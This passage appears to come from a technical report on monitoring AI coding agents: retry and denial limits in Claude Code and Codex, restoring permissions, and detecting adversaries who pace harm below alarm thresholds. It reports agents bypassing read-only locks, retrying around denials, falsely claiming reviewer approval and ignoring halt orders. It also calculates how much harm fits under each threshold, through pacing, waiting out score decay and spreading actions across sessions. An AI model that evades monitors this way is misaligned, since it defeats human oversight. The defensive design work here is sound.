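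One alert led OpenAI to make the sort of repair that Julisch recommended. After an "Access is denied" error, an agent tried several ways around the restriction before it switched to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that the wording of its instructions had encouraged this behavior. Rewriting the instructions made similar incidents less frequent but did not eliminate them.

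## Retries, repeat counts and stepping down after a block

Most blocks never reach a reviewer. The monitor blocks an action, and the agent learns of the block and carries on, often by trying the same thing again. A designer has to decide how many blocks an agent may accumulate before it faces a stronger sanction, and how it regains its permissions afterwards.

### The rule in Claude Code and Codex

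Anthropic's auto mode, the monitor in its coding agent Claude Code, is the best-documented example. For each action that needs a check, a language model first gives a one-word verdict under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it would allow the action, the action runs. Otherwise the model reads the same material again and reasons through the case before it decides. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

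| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cleared about 810 of the 850 calls that the filter would have blocked, but it also let through about five more of the 52 overeager actions. That is probably a good trade-off, since the filter alone would block 17 calls in an average harmless session of 200 calls. The 17% miss rate is a rough figure. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but read too much into something the user had said. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code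 change) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

When auto mode blocks an action, it returns the reason with an instruction to find a safer approach and not try to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and alerts the user. In the March version, if the agent was running unattended, auto mode ended the process instead.

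Auto mode became the default for most subscribers in August. It now has "hard" denials, which cover sending private data outside and which no user message can override. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on synthetic attacks by an outside tester fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the monitor.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, an unattended run no longer ends when it reaches either limit. Auto mode refuses the action and the agent keeps working. False alarms can therefore no longer end an overnight run, but the repeat count no longer limits how many times an unattended agent can try. An operator who wants the old limit could have a script count the denials and end the process.

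OpenAI has a similar rule for its coding agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second agent reviews any action that would leave the sandbox, the closed environment in which Codex normally works. Codex interrupts the current turn (its work on one user message) after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Any other result resets the count of consecutive denials. Codex sensibly avoids penalizing the agent for a slow server by reporting time-outs separately and telling the agent that a time-out does not prove an action unsafe.

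Anthropic's second limit counts total blocks in a session, so long sessions reach it through ordinary error. At a false-block rate of 0.4% per call, a harmless session of 5,000 calls would average 20 false blocks. OpenAI's second limit requires a denial rate of 20% over a rolling window of 50 reviews, which scattered errors will almost never produce. The rolling window is therefore the better design for agents that run for days.

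### What three blocks in a row can prove

At the March error rate, 55% of harmless 200-call sessions would contain at least one false block, as calculated earlier. A monitor that ended the session at the first block would therefore be too expensive. If wrongly ending a session costs $400, as in the coding example, the average cost would be $220 per harmless session.

Requiring three blocks in a row seems to solve the problem. If each call has a 0.004 chance of being falsely blocked and false blocks are independent, the chance that three particular calls in a row are all falsely blocked is 0.004³. A session of 200 calls has 198 places where such a run could start, so the chance of a run somewhere in the session is about 198 × 0.004³, or 1 in 80,000.

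False blocks are unlikely to be independent, though, because one misreading of the user's request can cause several. Suppose each false block makes another one on the next call 50% likely. A first false block then leads to three in a row a quarter of the time, and the chance for the session is

1 − e^(−198 × 0.004 × 0.25) = 18%

That is about 14,000 times the figure that assumes independence. The rule of three is still cheap if it only brings in a person. At $2 a hold, it would cost an average of 36 cents per harmless session, compared with $72 if the monitor terminated sessions instead of holding them.

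Published data do not show how strongly false blocks cluster. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, include a denial. If each call had an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, sessions averaging 26 calls would produce that figure, but so would longer sessions with clustered denials. Some of the denials were also presumably correct. A team can measure clustering in its own logs by counting how often one false block follows another.

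### What retries are worth to a harmful agent

Allowing retries makes false blocks tolerable but gives a harmful agent more chances. If the monitor misses a share m of dangerous actions and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. The table uses the 17% miss rate. In the middle row, the monitor always misses 14% of harmful aims and has a 3.5% chance of missing each attempt at the rest.

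| How the misses are related | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17% | 43% | 98% |
| Partly shared cause | 17% | 23% | 58% |
| Same verdict every time | 17% | 17% | 17% |

Anthropic's explanation of its misses supports the lower rows, because the user's ambiguous remark stays in the record and can mislead the monitor at every attempt. But agents seldom repeat a command exactly, and an attempt with a different tool may lack the detail that led to the first block. The independent row is safer to plan with, and it also shows the risk in unattended runs, where the agent may get 20 attempts instead of three.

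When an agent repeats an identical call, the monitor should repeat its earlier verdict unless something relevant has changed. Judging the call afresh would only give the monitor another chance to allow it by mistake. Some blocked calls do become acceptable later. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a policy under which an agent may install software only after running a vulnerability scan, so the monitor should block a request made before the scan and allow the same request afterwards.

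Approvals, by contrast, should not carry over to retries, because a retry can differ from what the user approved. In a case from *NOMOS* (2026), a customer confirmed an airline booking, the booking failed because of a formatting error, and the agent tried again without telling the customer. The monitor blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the customer's confirmation. Such a block will annoy customers when the two bookings are identical.

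The designer also has to choose what happens when the attempts run out. The design in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history. In *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), the study of transaction agents that Dantas and colleagues described in their survey, the system instead accepted the agent's last proposal by default after three attempts in one turn. The researchers chose this default to keep the experiment moving, and they counted any resulting violations. In a live system, the same default would reward an agent for persisting.

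### How agents react to warnings and denials

An honest agent that understands a warning will usually change its behavior. A confused one may mistake the block for a technical fault and try to fix it. A hostile agent can ignore the warning or use it to work out what the monitor detects. The 2026 experiments suggest that confusion is very common and that stating the rule clearly removes most of it.

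Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, started from 100 real coding sessions. In each, a language model played the user and the computer and steered the agent towards editing a file that turned out to be read-only. The three agents each bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions, for instance by changing the file's permissions. They then added a rule to the project instructions forbidding agents to edit read-only files or change their permissions. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never bypassed the protection. Kimi K3 still did so in 13 sessions, and in one of them it called the rule a hard constraint and then looked for a way around it.

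The tool results were simulated and the judge was a model related to DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the exact rates may differ in live systems. But the fall from about 90 to zero is too large for these limitations to explain. Most of these agents apparently mistook a prohibition for a broken setting.

Honest agents can also collect many denials. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran 12 coding agents under strict limits on network access, files and privileges, without telling the agents. Runs that hit the network block recorded an average of 10.5 network denials. On tasks that remained solvable, the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. The agents looked for other routes, many of them legitimate, such as building a program from source when they could not download it. A monitor that only counted denials would have treated this persistence as an attack.

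Persistence varies widely between agents. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of coding agents behind an enforced gate, one agent made all the blocked attempts. In one run it sent seven denied requests, using four different methods, before reporting that it needed confirmation. Some persistence is plainly improper. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe evasion of monitoring in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions, including cases where agents falsely claimed a reviewer had approved their work.

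Explaining a block to an agent can point it back to its task. In an example from *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), an agent is refunding an overpayment to Bob when a planted note tells it to pay an attacker instead. The monitor refuses the payment and warns the agent that the user never named that recipient. The agent then sends the refund to Bob.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured how explaining denials affected five Qwen models, most of them small. When a denial named the broken rule and gave a hint, total blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. The share of denied actions that agents later carried out properly, after meeting the missing requirement, rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Task success rose by only two percentage points, which could be chance.

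Recovery also depends on the model. Sah and colleagues found that agents running on two fairly small models completed between almost none and 21% of their tasks after a block. OpenAI's Codex does better. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of its denials. In the paper's illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, the reviewer denied seven. Codex then found a safer path in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three.

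An agent can use the reasons for a block to work out exactly what the policy allows, so the system in *KAIJU* (2026) returns only a generic error. That may be right where attackers are common, but confused agents then don't learn why they were blocked. Naming the rule but not what triggered it, as recommended earlier, is a reasonable compromise. Claude Code now partly does this, in that the agent in most sessions receives the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", without a written explanation.

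Where a warning appears also affects whether an agent acknowledges it. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, sent agents an order to halt partway through a server check. When the order arrived inside the output of a command, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never mentioned it in 20 trials. When it arrived as a message in the conversation, they mentioned it in all 20 but finished the task anyway. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of trials on the same task. Software that ended the run directly stopped the agent in all 120 trials. These are old models, and newer ones may obey more often, but a designer should not rely on asking an agent to stop.

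*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that in teams of agents, a warning from an honest agent in the team's chat reduced cheating, but a note in the shared record did not.

*Deviant Machines* (2026) cautions that penalties in training may teach a model to evade the monitor unless developers keep the signals they penalise separate from the ones they monitor. Training agents on the monitor's verdicts so that they need fewer warnings therefore carries this risk.

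### When a denial should raise scrutiny of the next attempt

Suppose that blocking a harmless action costs K and that blocking a harmful one prevents damage of H. Write o for the odds that the session is harmful and L for the likelihood ratio of the proposed action. By the expected-loss rule, the monitor should block when

o × L > K / H

An earlier denial and the agent's response to it together multiply the odds that the session is harmful by some factor r. The monitor should then block when L > K / (r × o × H), which divides the evidence it needs from the new action by r. Scrutiny should rise only if r is above 1, meaning harmful sessions are more likely than harmless ones to produce this denial and response.

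A denial alone gives a small r in a long session. At the March error rates, at least one denial occurs in 55% of harmless 200-call sessions and in 92% of harmful 200-call sessions with one dangerous attempt, so r is 1.7.

The agent's next move can be much better evidence, provided the denial was clear. Suppose a harmful agent looks for another way to the same outcome 90% of the time, and that Lim and Neo's agents stand in for harmless ones. After an unexplained lock, their agents looked for another way about as often, so r for the second attempt is about 1 and the attempt is almost no evidence that an agent is harmful. Once the rule was explicit, the rate was 13% for Kimi K3 and 4% on average across the three agents, which puts r between 7 and 21.

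In the coding example, the probability of harm starts at 0.001%. One denial raises it to 0.0017%, which calls for nothing beyond logging. If the agent then tries to get around a rule that the monitor has explained, the probability rises to between 0.012% and 0.035%, and the monitor should hold the action for a person. A clear reason therefore helps honest agents and also makes the others easier to recognise. (The 90% is invented, and a stated project rule may not have exactly the same effect as a reason attached to a denial.)

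To count repeats, the monitor has to recognise two attempts at the same outcome. It should compare what the actions would do and to which target, since a second upload of the same notes may use a different command. It also needs a record of blocked calls. *MENTOR* describes a rival system whose judge received only the calls that had gone through, so agents often repeated a blocked call and got the same explanation each time. An allowed action between two attempts should not reset the count. If an agent is refused an upload, reads a file and then tries another upload, the monitor should count two attempts in a row.

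When the agent takes the permitted route, it is safer to let its suspicion score decline at the normal rate than to lower it further for complying. The same formula implies a further reduction, but a hostile agent can also comply and wait.

### Giving permissions back

Unless a monitor can lift restrictions, it will eventually restrict every long session, but if it lifts them too easily, it will keep switching them on and off. In the earlier sequence of flags, the CUSUM reached 2.80 at action 17. If the monitor restricted the agent at 2.80 and lifted the restriction below 2.80, the next unflagged action would lower the score to 2.72 and end the restriction.

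A monitor should use separate thresholds for raising and lowering a response. If it restricts an agent at a score of 2.80 and relaxes the restriction at 1.00, the agent needs 23 unflagged actions in a row to bring its score down that far. The gap between the thresholds should be larger than the 0.92 that a single flag adds in this example.

Quiet behaviour under a restriction is weaker evidence than it looks. After the monitor cuts off network access, the absence of uploads proves nothing, because the agent can't upload. The score should decline only for actions in which the agent had a real opportunity to repeat the suspected behaviour. That makes automatic decay suitable for mild responses and unsuitable for strong ones. The following limits are a starting point for the coding agent:

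| Response in force | Condition for lifting it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Closer logging or a warning | The score falls below the lower threshold | The monitor |
| Holds on one kind of action | A reviewer approves, or the task no longer needs the action | A reviewer |
| Removed tools or network access | A reviewer has found the cause of the flags | A reviewer |
| Termination or revoked credentials | Someone has repaired the cause and issued new credentials | The owner of the system |

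Human clearance should be narrow, because approving an action is different from trusting the agent again. Codex and Claude Code both make this distinction. In Codex, a user can approve one retry of a recently denied action. The approval covers only that exact action, and the reviewer agent checks it again and may still refuse. In Claude Code, approving the action that auto mode is asking about lets auto mode resume but does not reset the count towards 20.

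If the reviewer finds that the monitor was wrong about what the action did, the software should also delete that flag and any others with the same cause. If the action was risky but the user wanted it, the flag should stay, because the user may not want the agent's next risky action. Anthropic notes that repeated denials for one destination usually mean that the monitor lacks information about the company's systems, and recommends adding the destination to the monitor's list of trusted ones. This is often the right fix, but the reviewer should first confirm who owns the destination from a source other than the agent. Otherwise, an agent could get a destination onto the list by repeatedly trying to reach it.

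### Records that outlast a session

According to the companies' documentation, Claude Code keeps its total for one session, and Codex counts within one turn. The next session therefore starts from zero even if the last one ended badly, which is fair to the agent only if the cause of the trouble is gone.

A designer can carry over part of the suspicion. If b is the base rate, p the probability of harm at the end of the last session and s the chance that the same cause is still present, the next session should start at

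b + s × (p − b)

In the coding example, five flags gave a p of 4.5%. If there is a 1% chance that the cause persists, p starts the next session at about 0.046%, and the monitor should begin with holds. If the chance is 10%, p starts at 0.45%, and the monitor should restrict the agent from the beginning. If a reviewer has shown that the flags were false, p returns to the base rate.

A monitor should record each block against whatever probably caused it. If the cause was planted instructions, the record should be attached to the repository or web page that contained them, and every agent that opens that source should be treated with more suspicion. If the cause was a model version's tendency to bypass locks, the record should apply to all agents running that version and expire when the developer replaces it. Recording everything under one agent's name would be simpler, but a renamed copy would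 start with no record, while a new agent that took over the old name would be penalized for something it didn't do.

### Repeat offences and forgiveness

There is reason to treat repeated attempts more harshly, because each one is another chance for the monitor to miss a violation, and because trying to get around a clearly stated rule is evidence against the agent. The usual argument that heavier penalties discourage the next offence is weak here. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats it as unknown whether signs of disapproval from other agents change an agent's later conduct.

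The main argument for forgiveness is that a count doesn't separate misconduct from honest retries and false blocks. False blocks cluster, and long sessions collect more of both. Sanctions can also lead to further sanctions. If a monitor cuts off the network and the agent then runs into the block ten times, the average in tests by Davidovich and colleagues, a simple count would move the agent from restriction to termination without any new reason for suspicion. Denials that result from an existing restriction should therefore count for little unless the agent tries to defeat the restriction.

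A monitor can also relax its limits too readily. RATION loosens a limit after every intervention, which suits budgets that are probably too tight but would be a bad way to handle attempts to read other people's credentials.

A fair rule would escalate for a repeat only when the monitor had explained the earlier denial, a permitted alternative existed, and the agent was again trying to reach the same forbidden outcome. Other denials should count for less over time. When the coding agent's first upload was refused, the monitor would give it the reason and the address of the company's ticket system. After a second attempt to publish the notes, a reviewer would step in, and after a third, the agent would lose its network access until somebody had found out why it kept trying. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a similar balance for dealings between agents, in which others reduce an agent's standing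 in proportion to a verified breach and restore it once someone has remedied the breach.

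## Adversaries who pace their actions below the threshold

Retry counts work only if the agent does something the monitor will block. An adversary can instead pace a harmful task, spreading it over so many mild actions that no single action and no short run of actions reaches a threshold. The adversary may be an outsider who plants instructions in the files an agent reads, or it may be the model itself. Du and colleagues give the example of a planted log entry that keeps prompting an agent to restart a service. The agent has permission for every restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline. (A confused agent could do the same without any attacker, and the calculations below would still apply.)

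The designer should assume that the adversary knows the rule, then work out how much harm fits underneath it.

### What each rule tolerates

Suppose a monitor stops a session that collects 5 flags in any 50 consecutive actions. A session can then collect 4 flags in every 50 actions indefinitely, or 80 in 1,000, without being stopped. That is four times the rate in the coding example's harmless sessions, where the monitor flags 2% of actions. Because the monitor flags only 20% of harmful actions, a 1,000-action session with 80 flags would typically contain about 330 harmful actions.

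Stopping at 3 flags in 50 actions would halve the tolerated rate, to 40 flags in 1,000 actions. But the chance that a given stretch of 50 harmless actions reaches the limit would rise from 0.3% to 7.8%.

A CUSUM, the running total that subtracts an allowance at every step, also tolerates a steady rate. Suppose the monitor gives each action a suspicion score from 0 to 1 instead of a flag. The time to an alarm is then roughly

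actions before an alarm ≈ limit / (mean suspicion − allowance)

The table compares two settings.

| Mean suspicion per action | Allowance 0.10, limit 1.0 | Allowance 0.05, limit 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5 actions | 8 actions |
| 0.15 | 20 actions | 20 actions |
| 0.11 | 100 actions | 33 actions |
| 0.10 | No steady upward drift | 40 actions |
| 0.07 | No steady upward drift | 100 actions |

At a mean score of 0.10, random variation may still set off the left-hand rule eventually, but an adversary that controls its scores closely can avoid that variation. Over n actions, the total suspicion score can reach the CUSUM's limit plus n times its allowance without setting off an alarm. For 1,000 actions, that is 101 with the left-hand setting and 52 with the right-hand one. The right-hand setting, with its lower allowance, detects a sudden attack more slowly and is more likely to flag harmless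 work that looks risky. For example, a database clean-up that averages 0.07 would set off an alarm after about 100 actions.

A lifetime cap that stops every session at its 20th flag would limit an adversary however slowly it works, but it would also stop many long harmless sessions. Harmless sessions take about 1,000 actions on average to reach 20 flags. The cap would stop only about 0.3% of those with 500 actions, but 53% of those with 1,000. At $400 for each wrongful termination, that would cost an average of $212 per harmless 1,000-action session.

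A fairer cap would grow with the session. The monitor could subtract the 2 flags it expects in every 100 harmless actions and act only if the excess is larger than chance would produce in 1 harmless session in 10,000. If f₀ is the harmless flag rate and f the rate in the session, the number of actions before the excess is large enough is about

n ≈ 13.8 × f₀(1 − f₀) / (f − f₀)²

If one action in nine is harmful, the flag rate rises to 4%, and the excess becomes large enough to trigger the alarm after about 680 actions, 75 of them harmful. If only one in 18 is harmful, the flag rate is 3%, and the same test needs about 2,700 actions, 150 of them harmful. Halving the pace quadruples the delay, so the adversary does twice as much harm before the alarm. Better statistics can't remove this problem, because a weaker signal takes longer to distinguish from noise.

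### Slow port scans

Network defenders faced pacing long before agents existed. In a port scan, an attacker tries many addresses on a network to find a vulnerable server. Early detectors counted how many addresses one source had contacted within a fixed time. By default, Snort, a free intrusion detector, flagged a source that contacted five addresses within 60 seconds. An attacker could therefore try four addresses a minute without being flagged, and cover a network of 512 addresses in just over two hours.

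Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, replaced time windows with Wald's sequential test. Their detector records whether a source's first contact with each new address succeeds. Ordinary visitors usually know which address they want, while scanners guess and often try addresses where nothing answers. The researchers assumed that a contact succeeds 80% of the time for a harmless source and 20% of the time for a scanner, so each failure multiplies the odds of a scan by four and each success divides them by four. They aimed to detect 99% of scanners with a 1% false-alarm rate, which sets the alarm threshold at a likelihood ratio of 99. A source crosses it once its failures outnumber its successes by four. Because the test ignores the time between contacts, scanning more slowly doesn't help a scanner stay below the threshold.

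A test on a day of traffic at a large research laboratory compared the method with Snort and Bro, the detector the laboratory already used. Bro flagged a source once it had contacted 20 different addresses, which works like a lifetime cap. For common services, it counted only failed contacts. The table gives the number of sources each method flagged and, for scanners, the average number of addresses they had contacted when flagged.

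| Sources | Sequential test | Bro | Snort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121 known scanners | 121, after 4.0 addresses | 121, after 21.4 | 63, after 16.8 |
| 692 suspected scanners | 659, after 4.1 addresses | 0 | 28, after 7.9 |
| 2,811 harmless sources | 30 | 0 | 57 |

Bro's perfect score on known scanners means little, since Bro had identified them in the first place. The result for suspected scanners is nearly circular, as the researchers admit. They counted a source as suspected if at least 80% of the addresses it tried had failed to respond, which is close to what their test measures. The difference in speed is better evidence, since the sequential test needed about a fifth as many contacts as Bro to detect the same known scanners.

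In this test, each success cancels a failure, so a scanner that already knows some working servers can keep its score down by contacting them. Jung and colleagues suggest giving less weight to successful contacts that don't fit the usual pattern of visits. In an agent monitor, routine reads of project files should likewise do little to offset an attempt to read someone else's password.

The assumed success rates can also go out of date. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011), in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, point out that hosts and services come and go in many networks. Harmless visitors to such a network will reach dead addresses more often, so the test will need new rates or a higher threshold.

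Schechter, Jung and Berger (2004), in *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, combined sequential testing with a limit on the rate of new connections to counter worms, programs that spread by scanning for new victims. The two controls complement each other because the rate limit restricts what a machine can do before the test produces a result.

### Stealthy attacks on industrial systems

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) measures how much damage an attacker can do without being detected. Industrial control software reads sensors and operates pumps and valves. A detector can use a model of the physical process to predict each reading, then raise an alarm if the reading it receives differs too much from the prediction. The attacker in the study knows the model, the test and the threshold, and sends false readings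 that always differ from the predictions by slightly less than would raise an alarm.

An attacker who stays below the alarm threshold is never detected, so the usual graph of detections against false alarms can't show which detector is better. The researchers instead plotted the largest deviation an undetected attacker could cause per unit of time against the average time between false alarms. The better detector allows a smaller deviation at the same false-alarm rate.

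If a detector checks each reading separately against a threshold τ, an attacker can falsify every reading by up to τ without raising an alarm. A CUSUM detector subtracts an allowance δ from each deviation and raises an alarm when the running sum exceeds a limit. The attacker can use up that limit once, but can then falsify each later reading by only δ. Long-run falsification therefore depends on the allowance, and raising the limit adds only a one-off amount.

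The researchers tested this on a room-sized water treatment plant. The software stopped filling one tank when its sensor showed 0.8 metres, and the tank overflowed at 1.1 metres, so an attacker had to hide a difference of 0.3 metres to cause an overflow. The researchers launched 20 undetected attacks that lasted about 40 minutes on average. A detector that judged each reading separately could prevent an overflow only with a threshold so low that false alarms were frequent. A CUSUM detector prevented overflows with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms, but that average is based on only about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation.

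Another attack made the water more acidic, which damages the plant's filters once the pH falls below 5. When the detector used a simple model of the process, an attacker could reach that level undetected in less than three minutes. With the most detailed model, it took more than five minutes. Urbina and colleagues state that no detector they tried could keep the pH above 5 forever. Better detection gave the operators more time, but this helps only if another safeguard acts in that time.

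Data from a working water facility with more than 100 controllers gave similar results. The CUSUM limited undetected false readings more than single-reading tests did, and predicting one sensor's readings from those of a closely related sensor limited them further. An agent monitor can use related records similarly, for instance by comparing the agent's tool calls with the network's log of outgoing data. An adversary would then have to keep both records looking normal.

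A designer can draw the same graph for an agent monitor. One axis would show the harm an agent could do in 1,000 actions without triggering an alarm, and the other would show the average number of harmless sessions between false alarms. A designer would learn more about pacing from this graph than from a detection rate measured on a fixed set of attacks, because an adversary who knows the threshold will adjust to it.

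### Accumulation needs a signal

The water plant's detector relied on physics, and it is less clear that a monitor can collect useful evidence from an agent's mild actions. Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, tested this for prompt injection, including attacks that split their instructions into harmless-looking pieces across a session. A fixed detector scored each message or tool result from 0 to 1, with an alarm threshold of 0.50. A CUSUM then added up the scores, using the median score of harmless events as its allowance.

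The first test used nine attacks with concentrated instructions and 40 harmless sessions. Accumulation had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.766 for scoring single events, a gain of 0.092 (95% confidence interval 0.025 to 0.155). Taking the highest score in each session did about as well, at 0.828, so most of the gain may have come from judging whole sessions. The first two figures are also not quite comparable, because accumulation ranks sessions and single-event scoring ranks events.

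To test slow attacks, Corll inserted four mild instructions into sessions in which a coding agent copied and uploaded code repositories. A separate model wrote the instructions without access to the detector, so it could not fit them to the detector's scores. Four attack sessions passed all the checks and stayed below the threshold, and Corll compared them with six sessions that contained harmless insertions. The increase in the CUSUM partially separated the two groups (AUC 0.708), but the increase in the highest single score did not (AUC 0.417). This suggests that accumulated evidence mattered, but two harmless sessions had larger CUSUM increases than two of the attacks, and the four attacks came from only three tasks.

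Corll points out that running four models on the same three tasks would not produce 12 independent cases, because the tasks determine so much of each session. The same caution applies to other benchmarks with many runs and few tasks.

The method failed when Corll extended it to file downloads and other ordinary actions. The AUC fell to 0.167, and the inserted instructions added nothing to the CUSUM in the three attacks that passed the checks. The detector gave nearly every action a score of about 0.42, whether or not it was part of an attack. No allowance between 0.25 and 0.50 made the attacks accumulate more than the harmless insertions.

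Accumulation can therefore only amplify an existing signal. In Corll's tests, it could help only when an attack's actions scored in the narrow band between the allowance, at roughly 0.43 to 0.45, and the alarm threshold of 0.50. Likewise, in the coding example, if the monitor flags 2% of a paced attack's actions, the same rate as in harmless work, each result has a likelihood ratio of 1, and 1,000 results leave the odds of harm unchanged.

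Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safety Does Not Compose* that if everything a monitor reads has the same probability distribution in an attack as in harmless work, its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, however capable the monitor is. Only evidence the monitor doesn't already read can improve detection. In one of their test attacks, all the actions looked normal, and the only clue was that an approval predated the rejection it was supposed to overturn. A monitor without access to approval dates could not have found this.

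The LoopHarness system keeps such records as an agent works through a series of tasks. It reduced the success rate of these attacks from 97.6% to 0.1%. Each type of attack broke a rule that one part of LoopHarness was built to enforce, so the result shows that the rules work when somebody has written them. It is little evidence of how well the system would stop attacks that nobody has anticipated.

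### Longer memories and slower decay

A monitor can run several windows at once. If it keeps the limit of 5 flags in 50 actions and adds a limit of 30 in 1,000, the short window still catches bursts, and an adversary can raise only 29 flags in 1,000 actions without reaching a limit, down from 80. About 2% of harmless sessions with 1,000 actions would reach the new limit. That costs an average of 4 cents per harmless session if the response is a $2 hold and about $8 if it is termination, so reaching a long window's limit should normally lead to a review.

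Slower decay also lengthens the memory. Suppose a score falls to a fraction γ of its value after each quiet task, and the monitor blocks sensitive actions while the score is at least θ. After an event that raises the score to ρ, the block ends after

⌊ln(ρ/θ) / ln(1/γ)⌋ + 1 quiet tasks

where the brackets mean rounding down. With ρ at 0.8, θ at 0.5 and γ at 0.7, the answer is two. Wu, Jia and colleagues confirmed this in 200 simulated attacks for each waiting time. After one quiet task, the monitor blocked every attack that reached the sensitive action. After two, it blocked none, and 97% of the attacks succeeded.

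Raising γ to 0.99 would lengthen the wait to 47 quiet tasks, but an adversary could still wait that long. A harmless agent that had set off one false alarm would have to wait just as long before taking sensitive actions, so increasing the protection also makes false alarms more disruptive for harmless users.

In LoopHarness, an agent's score never falls by itself once the agent has broken a fixed rule. In the same test, no attack succeeded at any waiting time. But an attacker can deliberately trigger the permanent block, and when the researchers simulated this, no run completed all its harmless tasks. They recommend a verified clearance that covers only the affected work. A permanent record is reasonable if such a clearance exists and somebody is available to grant it.

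### Totals of irreversible effects

The most useful defence against pacing is a separate running total of damage, such as data sent, money moved or records deleted, because it still works when the suspicion score contains no signal.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000. The company was willing to risk a total loss of $250,000. When a price alert prompted all the agents to buy at once, limits on individual orders allowed losses averaging 2.4 times that amount, and losses exceeded $250,000 in all 300 runs. A shared budget prevented this in every run. Before each purchase, trusted software charged the budget for the loss that would probably remain after refunds and other repairs, and refused the purchase if the budget was too small.

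When an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces, limits on individual orders let all of it through. The shared budget let through $459,000, however finely the attacker divided the transfer.

Pacing was more effective, and 72% of a paced campaign went through when the budget refilled in each of three periods. Any budget that refills lets an adversary keep acting at some rate indefinitely, as a time window does. A limit of $1,000 a week allows $52,000 a year, so a designer might add a limit of $5,000 a quarter, which reduces the yearly maximum to $20,000.

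The budget also blocked legitimate purchases. All routine orders before the price alert went through, but only 14% of the orders in the rush did, because once the budget ran out, later orders had to wait for the next period. Letting a person approve up to 50 exceptions per period allowed 93% of those later orders and added $75,000 of risk that someone had knowingly accepted.

These results come from a simulation that mostly used the correct charges. When the software charged half the correct amount, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. Setting the right charge is fairly easy for money but much harder for a customer's address or a private message. For those, a count of records sent outside the company may be the best available total.

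LoopHarness has a related limit on irreversible actions that break its authorisation rules. If it stops after B such actions and checks the count at least once every m of them, at most B + m − 1 can happen, however long the agent runs. With B = 3 and a check after every action (m = 1), the maximum is three. This guarantee does not depend on a language model's judgement, but it covers only violations that fixed rules can recognise.

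### Pooling by credential or account

An adversary can spread its actions across sessions as well as over time. If the monitor tolerates four flags per session, it tolerates 40 across ten sessions. The monitor can prevent this by adding up the evidence from all activity that involves the same credential, account or target.

Suppose an attack adds one flag to each of 50 sessions of 20 actions. A monitor that looks at one session at a time would detect almost nothing. Across all 1,000 actions, harmless work would produce about 20 flags, with a standard deviation of 4.4. The attack would raise the total to about 70, far more than chance could explain.

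Pooling can also hide an attack. If 5,000 sessions share an account, harmless work produces about 2,000 flags, with a standard deviation of 44. A single session with five flags would not stand out in that total, so the monitor should keep the session scores too.

The main drawback is the harm to innocent users who share an identity with a suspicious one. In the port-scan study, 29 of the 30 false alarms involved web crawlers and proxies. A proxy passes on traffic from many people, so blocking its address would cut off all of them. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found a similar effect in the purchasing simulation. When one part of the company misbehaved and used up the shared budget, another could complete only 48% of its work. Giving the misbehaving part a smaller budget of its own raised that figure to 89%.

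Organisations can reduce this drawback by giving each agent or job its own credential, which makes the pools smaller and more meaningful. When a pooled score crosses a threshold, the monitor should start by alerting a person or restricting the sessions that contributed most. Revoking a credential that hundreds of sessions share would be a drastic response to evidence from a few of them.

### Random audits and undisclosed thresholds

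A random audit ignores the score. If reviewers check a share a of all actions and recognise a harmful one with probability d, the chance of finding at least one of n harmful actions is

1 − (1 − ad)ⁿ

The formula does not include time, so an adversary gains nothing by acting more slowly. If reviewers audit 1% of actions and recognise every harmful one they see, 80 harmful actions would lead to a discovery 55% of the time. If they recognise only 13.6% of dangerous actions, as in Anthropic's test of permission prompts, the figure falls to 10%.

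A company with 10,000 sessions of 20 actions a day would have to check 2,000 actions daily to audit 1%. At four minutes each, that would take more than 130 hours. It is better to sample actions that could do lasting harm. If one action in 50 sends data outside the company, auditing 1% of those takes 160 minutes a day. Reviewing them afterwards doesn't delay anybody, but strangers may read private work, so the company should tell users about the audits and limit what reviewers can see.

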